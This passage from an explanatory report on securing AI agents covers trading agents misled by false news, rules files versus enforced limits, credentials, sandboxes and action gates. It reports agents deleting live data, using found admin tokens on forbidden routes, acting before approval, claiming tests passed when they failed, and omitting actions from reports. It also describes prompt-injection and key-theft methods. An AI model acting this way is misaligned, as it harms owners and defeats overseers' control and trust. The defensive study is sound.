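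Historical tests have other weaknesses. *TradeTrap* left out fees and slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price it gets. Those costs would have hurt the agent that made 391 trades the most. Of the 80 trading systems Xia and colleagues surveyed, only 47 reported transaction costs and only 48 dealt with survivorship bias, which makes results look better by leaving out companies that later failed. Past prices also do not react to a test agent's orders, so replays can show that bad information changes an agent's decisions, but not how much money the agent would lose in a live market or how its trades would affect other investors.

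Wang and Saxena's test of individual decisions avoids some of these problems, but it required an immediate order based on a short description, whereas a real agent might search for a second source before selling. None of the papers in their review of 15 published trading-agent designs describes both recording where a story came from and requiring another source to confirm it, which suggests that builders have not made a second source a requirement.

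Seven of the designs have public code, and none of that code enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale after a set loss) outside the language model. These are research prototypes that cannot place real orders until someone connects them to a broker. But two of them run model-written code on the operator's computer without a sandbox, so a planted news story could cause not only a bad trade but also the kind of damage usually associated with coding agents.

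### Many agents selling at once

One investor's agent selling 300 shares will hardly affect the price of a large company. But if hundreds of agents read the same report and use models that respond to it in the same way, their combined sales can use up the available buy orders. The price then falls, and some agents treat the fall as another reason to sell.

Wang and Saxena simulated this with a single stock worth $100. The market included traders who bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above. They then added up to 800 agents, each with 300 shares, that bought and sold as often as the three language models had in the earlier tests. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, about how long TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took to make one.

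A flash crash here means a fall of at least 5 per cent below the stock's true value. The false SEC report caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 per cent with 150 and 92 per cent with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a crash, whichever of the three models the agents followed. In a typical run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The agents' owners lost an average of 5.2 per cent of their holdings, because many of the shares were sold near the lowest price.

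Timing explains much of this. In the same market, a seller who sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6 per cent. Four hundred agents together held the same number of shares, but each sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within about four minutes.

DeepSeek agents made price falls worse even without false news. When another seller started a fall, they sold too once their own shares had lost money. With 400 of them in the market, a 2.6 per cent fall grew to 6.7 per cent. They also deepened a crash the size of the 2010 flash crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. Luna agents added nothing to either fall because they did not trade on price changes alone. Gemini agents bought some of the cheaper shares but still made both falls somewhat worse.

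The results depend on several assumptions. Wang and Saxena based the main simulation on a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the AI trading accounts Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and respond to the same report. Real agents also don't share a timetable. When each agent's decision cycle lasted between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 per cent of runs, but 600 did so in 97 per cent.

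The simulated market's simplifications could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Its other traders know the stock's true value and reliably buy when it is cheap, while real buyers may hesitate until they know whether a report is true. But a real market might have many more buyers, and some might expose the hoax before most agents had acted. The simulation is good evidence that similar agents could cause a crash, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how many it would take on a real exchange.

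### Whether language models make herding worse

Ordinary trading algorithms already herd without modern language models. In 2013, automated systems sold on a single false headline about the White House, and American shares lost $136 billion in value within minutes, according to Wang and Saxena.

The simulation also gives this objection some support. Wang and Saxena added a stop-loss that sold an agent's shares after a 3 per cent loss. This simple rule turned 400 of 450 price shocks into collapses of more than half the stock's value, because each round of sales triggered the next. The results were far worse than anything the language models did in the standard simulation, which had no stop-loss.

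The usual reply is that language models are less predictable and that their users share suppliers. Gemini's users could not have predicted from its code, as the owner of a rule-based bot could, that removing Obama's name would raise its rate of selling from 28 to 96 per cent. If thousands of investors use the same model, it may behave unexpectedly for all of them in the same way at the same time.

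Firms that buy the same model instead of writing their own algorithms may inherit the same mistakes. In research, 12 of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed already used models from one family, OpenAI's GPT-4. Using several suppliers would help only where their models disagree. In the simulation, a mixture of the three models reduced the deepest fall in the 2010-sized crash from 17.3 per cent with DeepSeek alone to 12.8 per cent. All three models tended to sell on the false SEC report, so the mixture did almost nothing against it, and the market still crashed in 92 per cent of runs with 200 agents.

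The reply is therefore partly persuasive, but it does not show that language models herd more than older algorithms. Some models may calm a market that others would disturb. A market made up of Luna agents, for example, ignored the false White House report that automated systems reacted to in 2013. The danger arises when many accounts depend on models that share a weakness, and an investor cannot easily tell in advance which weaknesses the models share.

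Breeden warned in June that AI agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis, but she cited no case of this happening. The Bank of England is now studying the question with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Their study, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), will put language models in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compare their choices with those of rule-based managers.

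That comparison is the evidence missing from the argument over herding. The BIS also plans to look for the causes of similar behaviour, measure whether it worsens under stress and try ways of changing it. It has promised a report, but its website still listed the project as ongoing in late August 2026, with no results. Even a clear result would leave part of the question open, because the project studies how managers divide money among investments over time, while a crash like the one Wang and Saxena simulated is over within minutes.

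## Written instructions and enforced limits

A rule for an agent can be written as an instruction, which states what the user wants, or enforced as a limit on what can happen whatever the agent does. Only the enforced limit still holds when the model misreads the rule, no longer has it in its prompt, or follows an attacker's instructions instead.

Developers usually put standing instructions in a rules file, a plain-text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the harness adds to the prompt at the start of each session. The text of CLAUDE.md influences what the model tries to do, but Anthropic says it has no effect on what Claude Code allows. Developers set those limits with permission rules. If a developer adds a "deny" rule for a particular command, Claude Code blocks matching requests from the model. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the prompt, so the model has no information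 about it.

### One rule in two forms

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a sales report that reads from the company's live database, and adds "do not touch the live database". The instruction works only if it is still in the prompt when the agent reaches the database, and the agent recognises which database is live and puts the rule ahead of finishing the job. At Replit, an agent deleted live data after its user had told it to make no more changes. At PocketOS, an agent apparently thought it was deleting test storage.

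Suppose the developer instead gives the agent a credential that can read the live database but not write to it. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy may send the same deletion command, but the database server will return an error. It will return the same error if the command came from a prompt injection.

A read-only credential doesn't enforce everything covered by an instruction not to touch the database. The agent can still copy customers' addresses into a public log, which most people would say breaks the instruction. The limit also fails if the agent can get hold of a more powerful credential, as it could at PocketOS. And it blocks useful changes, so the agent can't correct a misspelt product name in the live data even if the developer wants it to.

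Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned instructions from real projects into checking scripts and ran them on changes that agents had made while those instructions were in force. Agents followed 54.4 per cent of the 2,053 instructions every time and 37.3 per cent never. These figures are rough, because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change to check, and only 71.3 per cent of the 94 scripts that one researcher inspected by hand tested the instruction correctly. Even among instructions with at least five relevant changes, though, most were followed either every time or never. Only 18 of the instructions concerned security, so the study provides little evidence about rules like the one protecting the database.

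### Four agents, a rules file and a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested security rules more directly. Dhuri, an independent researcher, published his predictions and analysis code before running Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Claude Code worked on 20 small programs and the others on 12. Each agent did the same tasks with no rules file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of similar length with no checkable rules. Dhuri scored the results with tests the agents could not read.

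The rules file did no measurable good on this ordinary programming work. Dhuri's automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across all the programs, but every one was a false alarm, so the file had nothing to prevent. It also did some harm, as Codex CLI's score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0 per cent without the file to 67.7 per cent with it. The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points.

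The fall came from one line about requests that might arrive twice, as when a customer clicks "pay" again because the page is slow. The file required programs to check a unique key on any such request, to avoid charging the customer twice. It also required agents to do exactly what each task specified and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI wrote programs that required the key even where the tasks had not mentioned it. The hidden tests sent no key, so they failed. With the neutral file, Codex CLI scored 100 per cent.

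The wording could be at fault, and Dhuri accepts that a better line might not have lowered the score. He also wrote both the rules and the tests, so the score partly measures Codex CLI's disagreement with his reading. But three agents read the line one way and the fourth read it another, and a developer who writes such a line can't easily know in advance which reading an agent will choose.

For the security tests, Dhuri gave Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode four opportunities to cross a boundary, each in five programs:

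- A service refused a request, but its documentation described an old route, marked "do not use", that would finish the job.
- The agent's token did not work, but a more powerful one was in an unrelated file, and the documentation described a destructive administrator command.
- Planted text told the agent to send its token to another address.
- A project file recommended an invented software package for a job that the programming language's standard tools could do.

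The rules file now included one extra rule about the boundary in question. For the first three boundaries, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter between the agent and a mock version of the service. The gate compared each request with a fixed list, then blocked and logged the forbidden ones. It contained no language model, and the agents could not change it.

Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every request. With the neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Codex CLI and OpenCode each sent a token to the planted address once, OpenCode used the forbidden route once, and Codex CLI added the invented package once.

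The gate's perfect record is unsurprising, since Dhuri programmed it to block exactly those requests. It would not have blocked a dangerous request missing from its list. But it worked even when the agent had read the rule and sent a forbidden request anyway. In one run with the rules file, OpenCode sent seven requests to the destructive route, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file. It reported only afterwards that the rules file required a second person's confirmation, which it did not have.

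Dhuri could not find out whether the rules file changes what agents do at these boundaries. He had planned to run the agents with and without the file, first with no gate and then with one. A mistake in his script left the gate on in all of those runs at the first three boundaries, so nobody knows how often the agents would have crossed without it. He also had only 15 runs for each boundary and file, fewer than the 20 he had set as the minimum for a verdict. He did all the scoring himself, and he had switched off the agents' own approval prompts, which might have stopped some of the attempts.

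One result in the study suggests that rules files can help. Without a file, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found in all five runs. With the neutral file, it did so in four of five. With the rules file, which said never to use a credential that the agent had not been given for the task, it tried once, and the gate blocked the attempt before the token reached the service. Five runs are too few to settle whether the rule made the difference.

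### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

With the rules file, Codex CLI reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests did. It had written its own tests, and those did pass, but they contained the same misreading as the program and so could not reveal it. The 11 steps came from four programs, where an early misreading carried over into later steps, so 11 in 36 is not a good estimate of how often this happens.

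This differs from inventing test results, which some users have reported agents doing. An agent can describe its checks accurately and still give its user false confidence. It can also leave things out. OpenCode's final messages did not mention three of the nine times it successfully used the token it had found. Evidence that the agent could not write or alter, such as Dhuri's hidden tests and the gate's log, is safer.

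A trading strategy written by an agent can also run without errors and still follow the wrong rule. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, gave five systems 97 requests for strategies to trade Chinese shares and tested the results on past prices. Codex CLI's strategies ran successfully on 91.75 per cent of the tasks but passed a full check against the request on only 81.44 per cent. One strategy ran normally but wrongly marked 140 entries as inactive.

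### Enforced checks on trading strategies

Mao and colleagues' own system, QuantHarness, passed the full check on 90.72 per cent of the tasks. In QuantHarness, a language model proposes each step in developing a strategy, and separate software decides whether that step goes ahead. The comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the enforced checks. The researchers tested the checks separately on 30 of the tasks, using GPT-5.5 as the model.

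In one of these tests, the model had a plan for assembling market data that was still awaiting approval. It could build the dataset immediately or wait through a short simulated delay, and it built early in 22 of 30 cases. The researchers then replayed those 22 requests with the approval check on and off. All 22 created a file with the check off, and none did with it on. The researchers report this as 22 of 30 escapes without the check and 0 of 30 with it.

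The 22 cases show how often GPT-5.5 acted early when it had something to gain, and the 0 shows that the check worked. These results do not compare an enforced limit with a written one, because the scenario did not recommend either choice. If the prompt had said "wait for approval", the model might have waited in most of the 22 cases. The harm was also slight, since an "escape" meant building a data file too soon in a system that could not place real orders. In ordinary runs, the model took no unauthorised action in any of the 30 tasks, even with the checks weakened. Mao and colleagues say the tests cover specific violations, not security against attackers in general.

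Another of their tests is a better measure of the model's judgement. They gave it a project history containing accepted, outdated and rejected decisions, along with the records needed to tell them apart. The model used an invalid decision in 11 of 30 cases. This never happened when the software passed on only the current decision. Removing old material from the prompt can therefore prevent some mistakes without a new instruction or a blocked action.

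In a final test, which involved no choice by the model, the researchers altered 14 strategies after approval. QuantHarness caught all 14 by comparing each file with the approved version. With the comparison turned off, all 14 went through.

### What only an instruction can convey

A permission system cannot enforce most of what developers want from an agent, such as error messages that are clear to a beginner or changes small enough for a colleague to review. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* found rules about code conventions and quality in 74.4 per cent of the projects that had instructions, and rules about building and delivering the software in 72.6 per cent.

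Even security rules often have no matching control. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code. Only 4.4 to about 16 per cent had a match, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. A deny rule can block a command that displays stored passwords, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because Claude Code's permission rules do not inspect the contents of a change. A deny rule also can't distinguish planned package releases from unplanned ones, so it would have to block every attempt to publish or none.

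A written rule without a matching enforced limit may still be covered by another safeguard, such as a separate program that scans for passwords. Developers can also write their own checks. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into automatic checks and reached 88.3 per cent compliance, compared with 67.0 per cent when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. But Yan points out that a rules file doesn't show which rules are enforced. A developer can write "never" in the file and reasonably assume that the rule is enforced when it isn't.

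Instructions can have a large effect. Yan cites earlier research in which an agent never acted outside its task when the prompt stated the task's scope, but did so 17.1 per cent of the time when the researchers removed that sentence. Anthropic advises developers to write concrete rules and keep the instruction file under 200 lines, because longer files reduce compliance. According to Dhuri's summary, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) found no detectable effect of file structure on compliance across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Compliance did seem to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session.

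Better training should make models follow instructions more often, though Voria and colleagues did not test this because they did not compare older and newer models. A very obedient model would also follow bad instructions. In a study by Xu and Wu that Dhuri describes, Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an out-of-date rules file in about 90 per cent of choices. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the old file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

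### When an instruction is enough

A written instruction is usually enough when a breach does little harm and is easy to notice and reverse. For example, if an agent ignores a rule about naming files, a reviewer can spot the mistake and rename the files.

A rule against deleting the live database is different because one breach can be a disaster, so the developer needs a limit that holds on every occasion. If an agent follows the rule 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 independent occasions on which it might break the rule is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Prompt injection makes the average even less reassuring, since an attacker can keep trying different wording until something works.

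It still helps to write the rule down, because an agent that meets an unexplained refusal may treat it as a fault to work around, as the agent at PocketOS did when its credential failed. Most agents in Dhuri's test instead stopped and reported the refusal, doing so in 44 of 45 runs. But OpenCode's seven requests to the destructive route show that some agents will try another method or another token, so the limit has to cover those too.

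## Restricting access: credentials and sandboxes

Owners can limit the damage from an agent by restricting its credentials, so that services reject harmful requests, and by running its commands in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach. Most owners need both. A read-only database key doesn't protect family photographs. A sandbox can keep the agent away from them, but a cloud provider will still accept any request with a valid key.

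### Limiting what a credential permits

The simplest way to limit an agent is to keep test and live systems in separate accounts, because an agent that holds only a test key cannot delete live data. If a task needs live data, the owner can issue a read-only key or one that allows a single kind of operation. The token at PocketOS, by contrast, covered the whole account.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar problem in December 2025, according to Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents. @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026) relays Docker's account that an engineer asked Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a small bug in a tool that tracks cloud spending. Kiro had an operator's permissions and chose to fix the bug by deleting the live environment and rebuilding it. The tool was down for 13 hours in a Chinese region. A small bug fix rarely requires permission to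 delete an environment, so a narrower credential would hardly have hindered the engineer.

Owners can also make a token expire after minutes or hours. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes how Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University hid decoy keys in 300 Docker images, which are packaged copies of software, and published them. In the first round, bots used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes, so a one-hour token would have expired too late. Thieves tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication. About a month after the last upload, somebody used one of those keys to empty an account in less than a day, which a one-hour token would have prevented.

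Narrow permissions worked better. In the second round, the researchers restricted some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and nobody used a restricted key to run a model. The experiment studied thieves, not agents, but a service applies a key's restrictions to both.

Many agents still depend on fixed keys, which can be limited in what they allow but usually work until somebody cancels them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, programs that connect agents to outside services through a common protocol. Of these, 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard way of issuing limited tokens that can expire.

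### Keys the agent never holds

A key with limited permissions can still leak if the agent can read it, because whatever an agent reads may reappear in its code, in a log or in a message to an outside service. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found that code changes made with AI help leaked secrets at more than twice the rate of changes made by people alone, according to @IT.

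A proxy program outside the sandbox can keep the real key out of the agent's reach. The agent receives a placeholder that grants no access, which Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an article on an open-source sandbox, calls a "phantom key". When the agent sends a request to GitHub, for example, the request first goes to the proxy, which checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

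This prevents the agent from copying the key but not from misusing it. Docker's sandbox product lets an agent log in to other computers with the developer's SSH key without giving it the key file. Malicious code in the sandbox can use the key in the same way while the sandbox is running, according to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*. A key behind a proxy therefore needs narrow permissions too.

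Keys are also easy to leave in a sandbox by accident. When Dhuri tested four agents, he ran each one as a user with few privileges, in a container that could reach only the model's provider and a mock service. But his test harness left keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment.

### Trading keys and subaccounts

Many cryptocurrency exchanges let customers choose separately whether an API key can read balances, trade or withdraw money. A trading bot normally needs only to read balances and trade. A thief who steals a key without withdrawal permission cannot directly send the money elsewhere.

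But the thief can still use the key to deliberately make bad trades. For example, he could offer a nearly worthless token at a high price and make the victim's account buy it from him. A list of permitted instruments blocks this if it contains only heavily traded assets, such as Bitcoin, where the thief can't easily move the price or choose who buys from him.

An exchange can restrict withdrawals to a list of accounts that the owner approved in advance. It can also accept a key only from the network address of the bot's own server, so a copied key does not work elsewhere. The server restriction does not help against false news or prompt injection, because in those cases the bot itself sends the bad order from the approved address.

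A subaccount limits how much money is at stake. If an investor with $20,000 moves $1,000 into a subaccount and gives the bot a key for that subaccount alone, the bot cannot access the other $19,000. The loss can still exceed $1,000 if the subaccount can borrow money or sell short, so the owner should disable both.

The owner also has to keep the wallet's balance low. Regularly moving surplus funds out of Lobstar Wilde's wallet would have reduced the loss from its mistaken gift.

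### What a sandbox isolates

Programs open files, connect to networks and start other programs by making requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in where they put the boundary between the agent's system calls and the real computer. Pillar Security, which compared 14 sandbox products for coding agents, distinguishes containers, user-space kernels and microVMs (small virtual machines). Lighter sandboxes use only the operating system's own rules.

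| Method | What it isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules, such as Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS | Files, system calls or network connections outside a permitted list | The agent still uses the computer's own kernel |
| Container | The agent's view of files, running programs and the network | A flaw in the shared kernel can break the boundary |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | Most contact with the real kernel, because a substitute handles the agent's system calls | Security depends on the substitute having no serious flaws |
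| MicroVM | The whole operating system, including a separate kernel | Shared folders and proxies still connect it to the computer |

Codex uses operating-system tools, Seatbelt or Bubblewrap, for sandboxing, according to *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026). NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox uses Landlock for files and seccomp to filter system calls. MicroVMs offer the strongest isolation in Pillar Security's comparison. One product boots them in about 150 milliseconds, compared with about 90 for a container-based rival, so start-up time is a poor reason to accept a container's weaker isolation.

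### One sandboxed command on Linux

Suppose a developer, Ana, asks an agent to run the tests for a shop's website, which she keeps in /home/ana/shop. The harness first starts a small launcher program. The launcher sets kernel rules that allow it only to read and run the system's programs in /usr, and to read and write in the shop folder and a temporary folder. It also moves into a separate network space with no outside connection. The launcher then replaces itself with the test command, which keeps all these limits.

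The tests read their source files and write their results in the shop folder as usual. But if a test tries to read /home/ana/.ssh, where Ana keeps her login keys, the kernel returns an error. A test that tries to contact an outside website also fails.

If the test command starts another program, the new program inherits the same limits. According to Help Net Security, Landlock's rules last for the life of the process, and no child process can remove them. This is why NVIDIA wants the operating system, rather than the harness, to enforce the limits.

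The agent receives the error in its next prompt and can ask Ana for more access. If the tests need a package from the internet, she can allow access to the site that supplies it, usually through a proxy that blocks connections to every other address.

### NVIDIA's required controls

NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents. One is blocking network connections except to known, trusted addresses. Without this block, text planted by an attacker could make an agent send them secrets or give them remote control of the machine. NVIDIA also recommends restricting the lookups that turn website names into network addresses, because an attacker can use them to carry data out.

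NVIDIA also requires the operating system to block writes outside the project folder. Some files elsewhere run automatically, such as the settings file a shell reads whenever the user opens a terminal. If an agent can add a command to that file, the command will run later outside the sandbox, with the user's full permissions.

The third mandatory control blocks changes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the project folder. These files can contain commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox, and can set which actions the agent may take without asking. An agent that can edit them can loosen its own limits. Projects often include these files, so one malicious file can affect everyone who downloads the project.

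NVIDIA lets a user approve a new network address or a write to an ordinary file outside the project, but not a change to a configuration file, which the user must edit by hand. This stops the agent from updating its own rules file, but it protects users who have become so used to approval requests that they no longer read them.

NVIDIA recommends but does not require blocking reads outside the project. Leaving this optional makes sense while the network is closed, because a secret the agent reads can't easily leave the machine. It is harder to defend once the agent can reach a service such as GitHub, where an attacker can also have an account. NVIDIA also recommends using virtual machines, keeping keys hidden from the agent, and regularly clearing old code and secrets from the sandbox.

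### AgentBouncer: judging each system call

Fixed rules can't distinguish unusual requests that are part of the job from those that aren't. Editing the shell's settings file makes sense when an agent is adding a folder to the user's command path, but not when it is correcting a web page. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested a system that uses a language model to make this distinction.

AgentBouncer intercepts system calls for files, programs and network connections before the kernel carries them out. It first checks a list of 60 routine permissions, such as running standard system programs, and its own earlier decisions in the same task. If these don't resolve the request, a language model receives the user's task, the agent's current tool call and explanation, and the requested access. The model judges whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. It refuses anything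 unsafe, and the less necessary a request seems, the more certain it must be that the request is safe. For web requests, a proxy also gives the model the full address and content.

The list and the stored decisions cover almost all requests for a decision, so the model handled only 7.8 of the 28,167 that an average task produced. AgentBouncer still raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and added about a third of a US cent in model costs.

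Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 attack goals with four places to put malicious instructions: the task itself, a deceptive tool, a planted script and the project's tests. One tool was described as checking a software patch but also deleted a system file that held group passwords. The tool call looked harmless, so defences that read only the agent's messages could not detect the deletion. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion but let the rest of the tool run, and the agent finished its task.

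| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed list alone | 0.00% | 8.24% | 13.91% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for commands | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model judges each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
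| AgentSentinel: a model judges events afterwards | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |

AgentBouncer stopped most attacks with no measurable loss of useful work. It refused some access during 3.42 per cent of harmless tool calls, but most of those calls recovered and finished. AgentSentinel also let the agent work, but it often acted too late. In 24 attacks, it killed the malicious program only after the full damage had occurred.

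The fixed list's result is weak evidence against ordinary sandboxes, because the list did not let the agent write to the project and almost every task was therefore bound to fail. An ordinary sandbox allows such writes, but Joos and Pradel did not include one in the comparison. It would have protected the password file without calling a model.

Most of the 36 successful attacks took steps that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The model also had no access to what an agent was writing to a file, so 5 of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in the shell's settings file succeeded. NVIDIA's fixed block on that file would have stopped all 20 attempts, but it would also have stopped legitimate changes by a developer's agent.

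AgentBouncer may do worse against a determined attacker than it did in this test. Joos and Pradel adapted the attack goals from an existing collection, and the judging model reads text that an attacker can influence. Attacks that put text in the task succeeded 14.12 per cent of the time, twice as often as the others. The attacks also mostly targeted the development machine, so the results don't show whether AgentBouncer would stop an agent from deleting a customer database on a remote server.

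### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox can't protect whatever the task has to change. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, confining the agent to the project folder could have prevented much of the damage outside it, but probably wouldn't have helped in most of the other cases. Docker's sandboxes let an agent work directly in the developer's own folder by default, but @IT describes an option that gives the agent a separate copy, so the developer can inspect the changes before accepting them. A copy helps less when the task is to change a live system, as it was at DataTalks.Club.

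Each service that the sandbox permits extends the agent's reach. If a developer allows connections to GitHub so that the agent can download code, the agent can also send secrets to an attacker's project there, unless something checks the account and the content. Docker warns that a long list of permitted addresses makes a sandbox that blocks everything by default behave more like one that allows everything.

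A very strict sandbox may protect nothing because its users switch it off. For example, if a compiler keeps downloaded packages outside the project folder, a sandbox that hides them can make every build fail. In the AgentBouncer study, AgentSpec's rules broke about a quarter of harmless tool calls, and few developers would put up with that for long. Companies can make some limits compulsory. Soldani writes that centrally managed policy is the only layer of control in Claude Code that a user cannot unset.

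Sandboxes can also fail. In 2026, security researchers reported escapes from the sandboxes of four coding agents, and OpenAI's agents escaped theirs before the July attack on Hugging Face, as *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recounts.

### The Docker Sandboxes credential flaw

An attacker may be able to steal a coding agent's keys without breaking out of the agent's sandbox. Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a microVM and keeps the developer's keys outside it, behind a proxy. On 30 November 2026, Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, disclosed a flaw that made the proxy send keys to an attacker. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* explains that the attack used a kit, a packaged agent configuration that a third party can supply and update.

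When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which addresses could receive each key. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, on later runs Docker checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, not the address. An attacker could therefore offer a harmless kit, wait for approval and then issue an update that redirected requests to their own server. The proxy would add the real key to these requests and send them there without asking the developer again. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) adds that the security log did not show that the request contained a key.

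The flaw first appeared in version 0.43.0 and affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, which enforces the approved addresses. Kennedy demonstrated the attack with a test key, and PCQuest reports no confirmation of widespread exploitation.

The agent stayed inside its virtual machine, which never held the real key. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped, because the mistake was in the program that decided where to send the key. Using the proxy was still safer than putting the key in the sandbox, where any malicious program could have read it without waiting for an update. But a proxy holds keys to many services, so it has to check the destination every time it uses a key.

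Another sandbox provider, Daytona (2026), told some customers in April to replace their keys after it fixed a different flaw. Replacing a key does not undo what a thief has already done with it, so the key's permissions still matter. A stolen GitHub token that can only read one project exposes that project's code, while one with full rights over an account could let the thief delete every project in it.

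## Approving actions one by one

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. At DataTalks.Club, the agent needed permission to delete cloud resources, and it deleted the wrong ones. An action gate checks each proposed action before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or escalates it, usually to a person. A person, a fixed rule or another language model may make that decision.

A gate's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Neither rate means much without the other, because a gate that blocks everything has a false-negative rate of zero.

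### People, rules and models as judges

A person reviewing a command knows what they asked for and can check things the command doesn't mention, such as whether customers are using a server that day. But people need at least a few seconds for each decision, and they have to be at the screen.

A fixed rule compares the command with a list and always gives the same answer for the same command. The check is also fast, taking a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task for the rule-based gate tested in *ParseGap* (Li, 2026). But rules don't account for what the user wanted, so they also block useful work. Agents finished 74 of 100 harmless tasks with Li's gate and 93 without it.

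A language model can read the user's request alongside the command and judge whether the request covers it. This takes seconds instead of milliseconds, and the model may not give the same answer twice. Model judges also vary a great deal, and one in the AgentBouncer study caused 72 per cent of harmless tool calls to fail.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a model and uses a person as a fallback. Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", a request from Anthropic's incident log. Branches are parallel versions of a project, and copies may exist on both the developer's machine and a server shared with colleagues.

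The agent starts by reading and searching the project's files. Claude Code allows this without review because it changes nothing. If the agent then edits a script in the project folder, Claude Code normally allows that too, since the developer can inspect and reverse the edit with Git.

Next, the agent proposes a command that deletes all the old branches on the shared server. Claude Code first checks the developer's settings for a matching rule. If no rule settles whether the command can run, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews it. Claude Code ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip this review.

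The classifier starts with a quick filter that answers yes or no in a single word and is told to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this filter. If it flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. It should block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

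Anthropic limits the classifier's input to the developer's messages, the agent's proposed actions and, in the current version, the CLAUDE.md file. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent could cause a bad decision by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also doesn't receive file contents, web pages or other tool output, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

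Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool output, it can't determine whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" looked up that name or made it up. When Anthropic let the classifier read both, though, it did worse on overeager actions. A version that read only the proposed actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

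When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer method. The developer can authorise the action in a message, but according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, that message has to name what makes the action dangerous. To let the agent overwrite a branch's shared history, for example, the developer must name the branch, not just say "You can force-push." After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer has to answer prompts again.

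Some runs have no person to approve actions. In March, Claude Code ended such runs when they reached the limit. Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which is more convenient but gives a misdirected agent more attempts.

By default, the classifier blocks Terraform's "destroy" command, which erased the DataTalks.Club platform. Grigorev had seen and accepted the command, so a block would have helped only if it had made him check what the command covered.

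### Who uses auto mode by default

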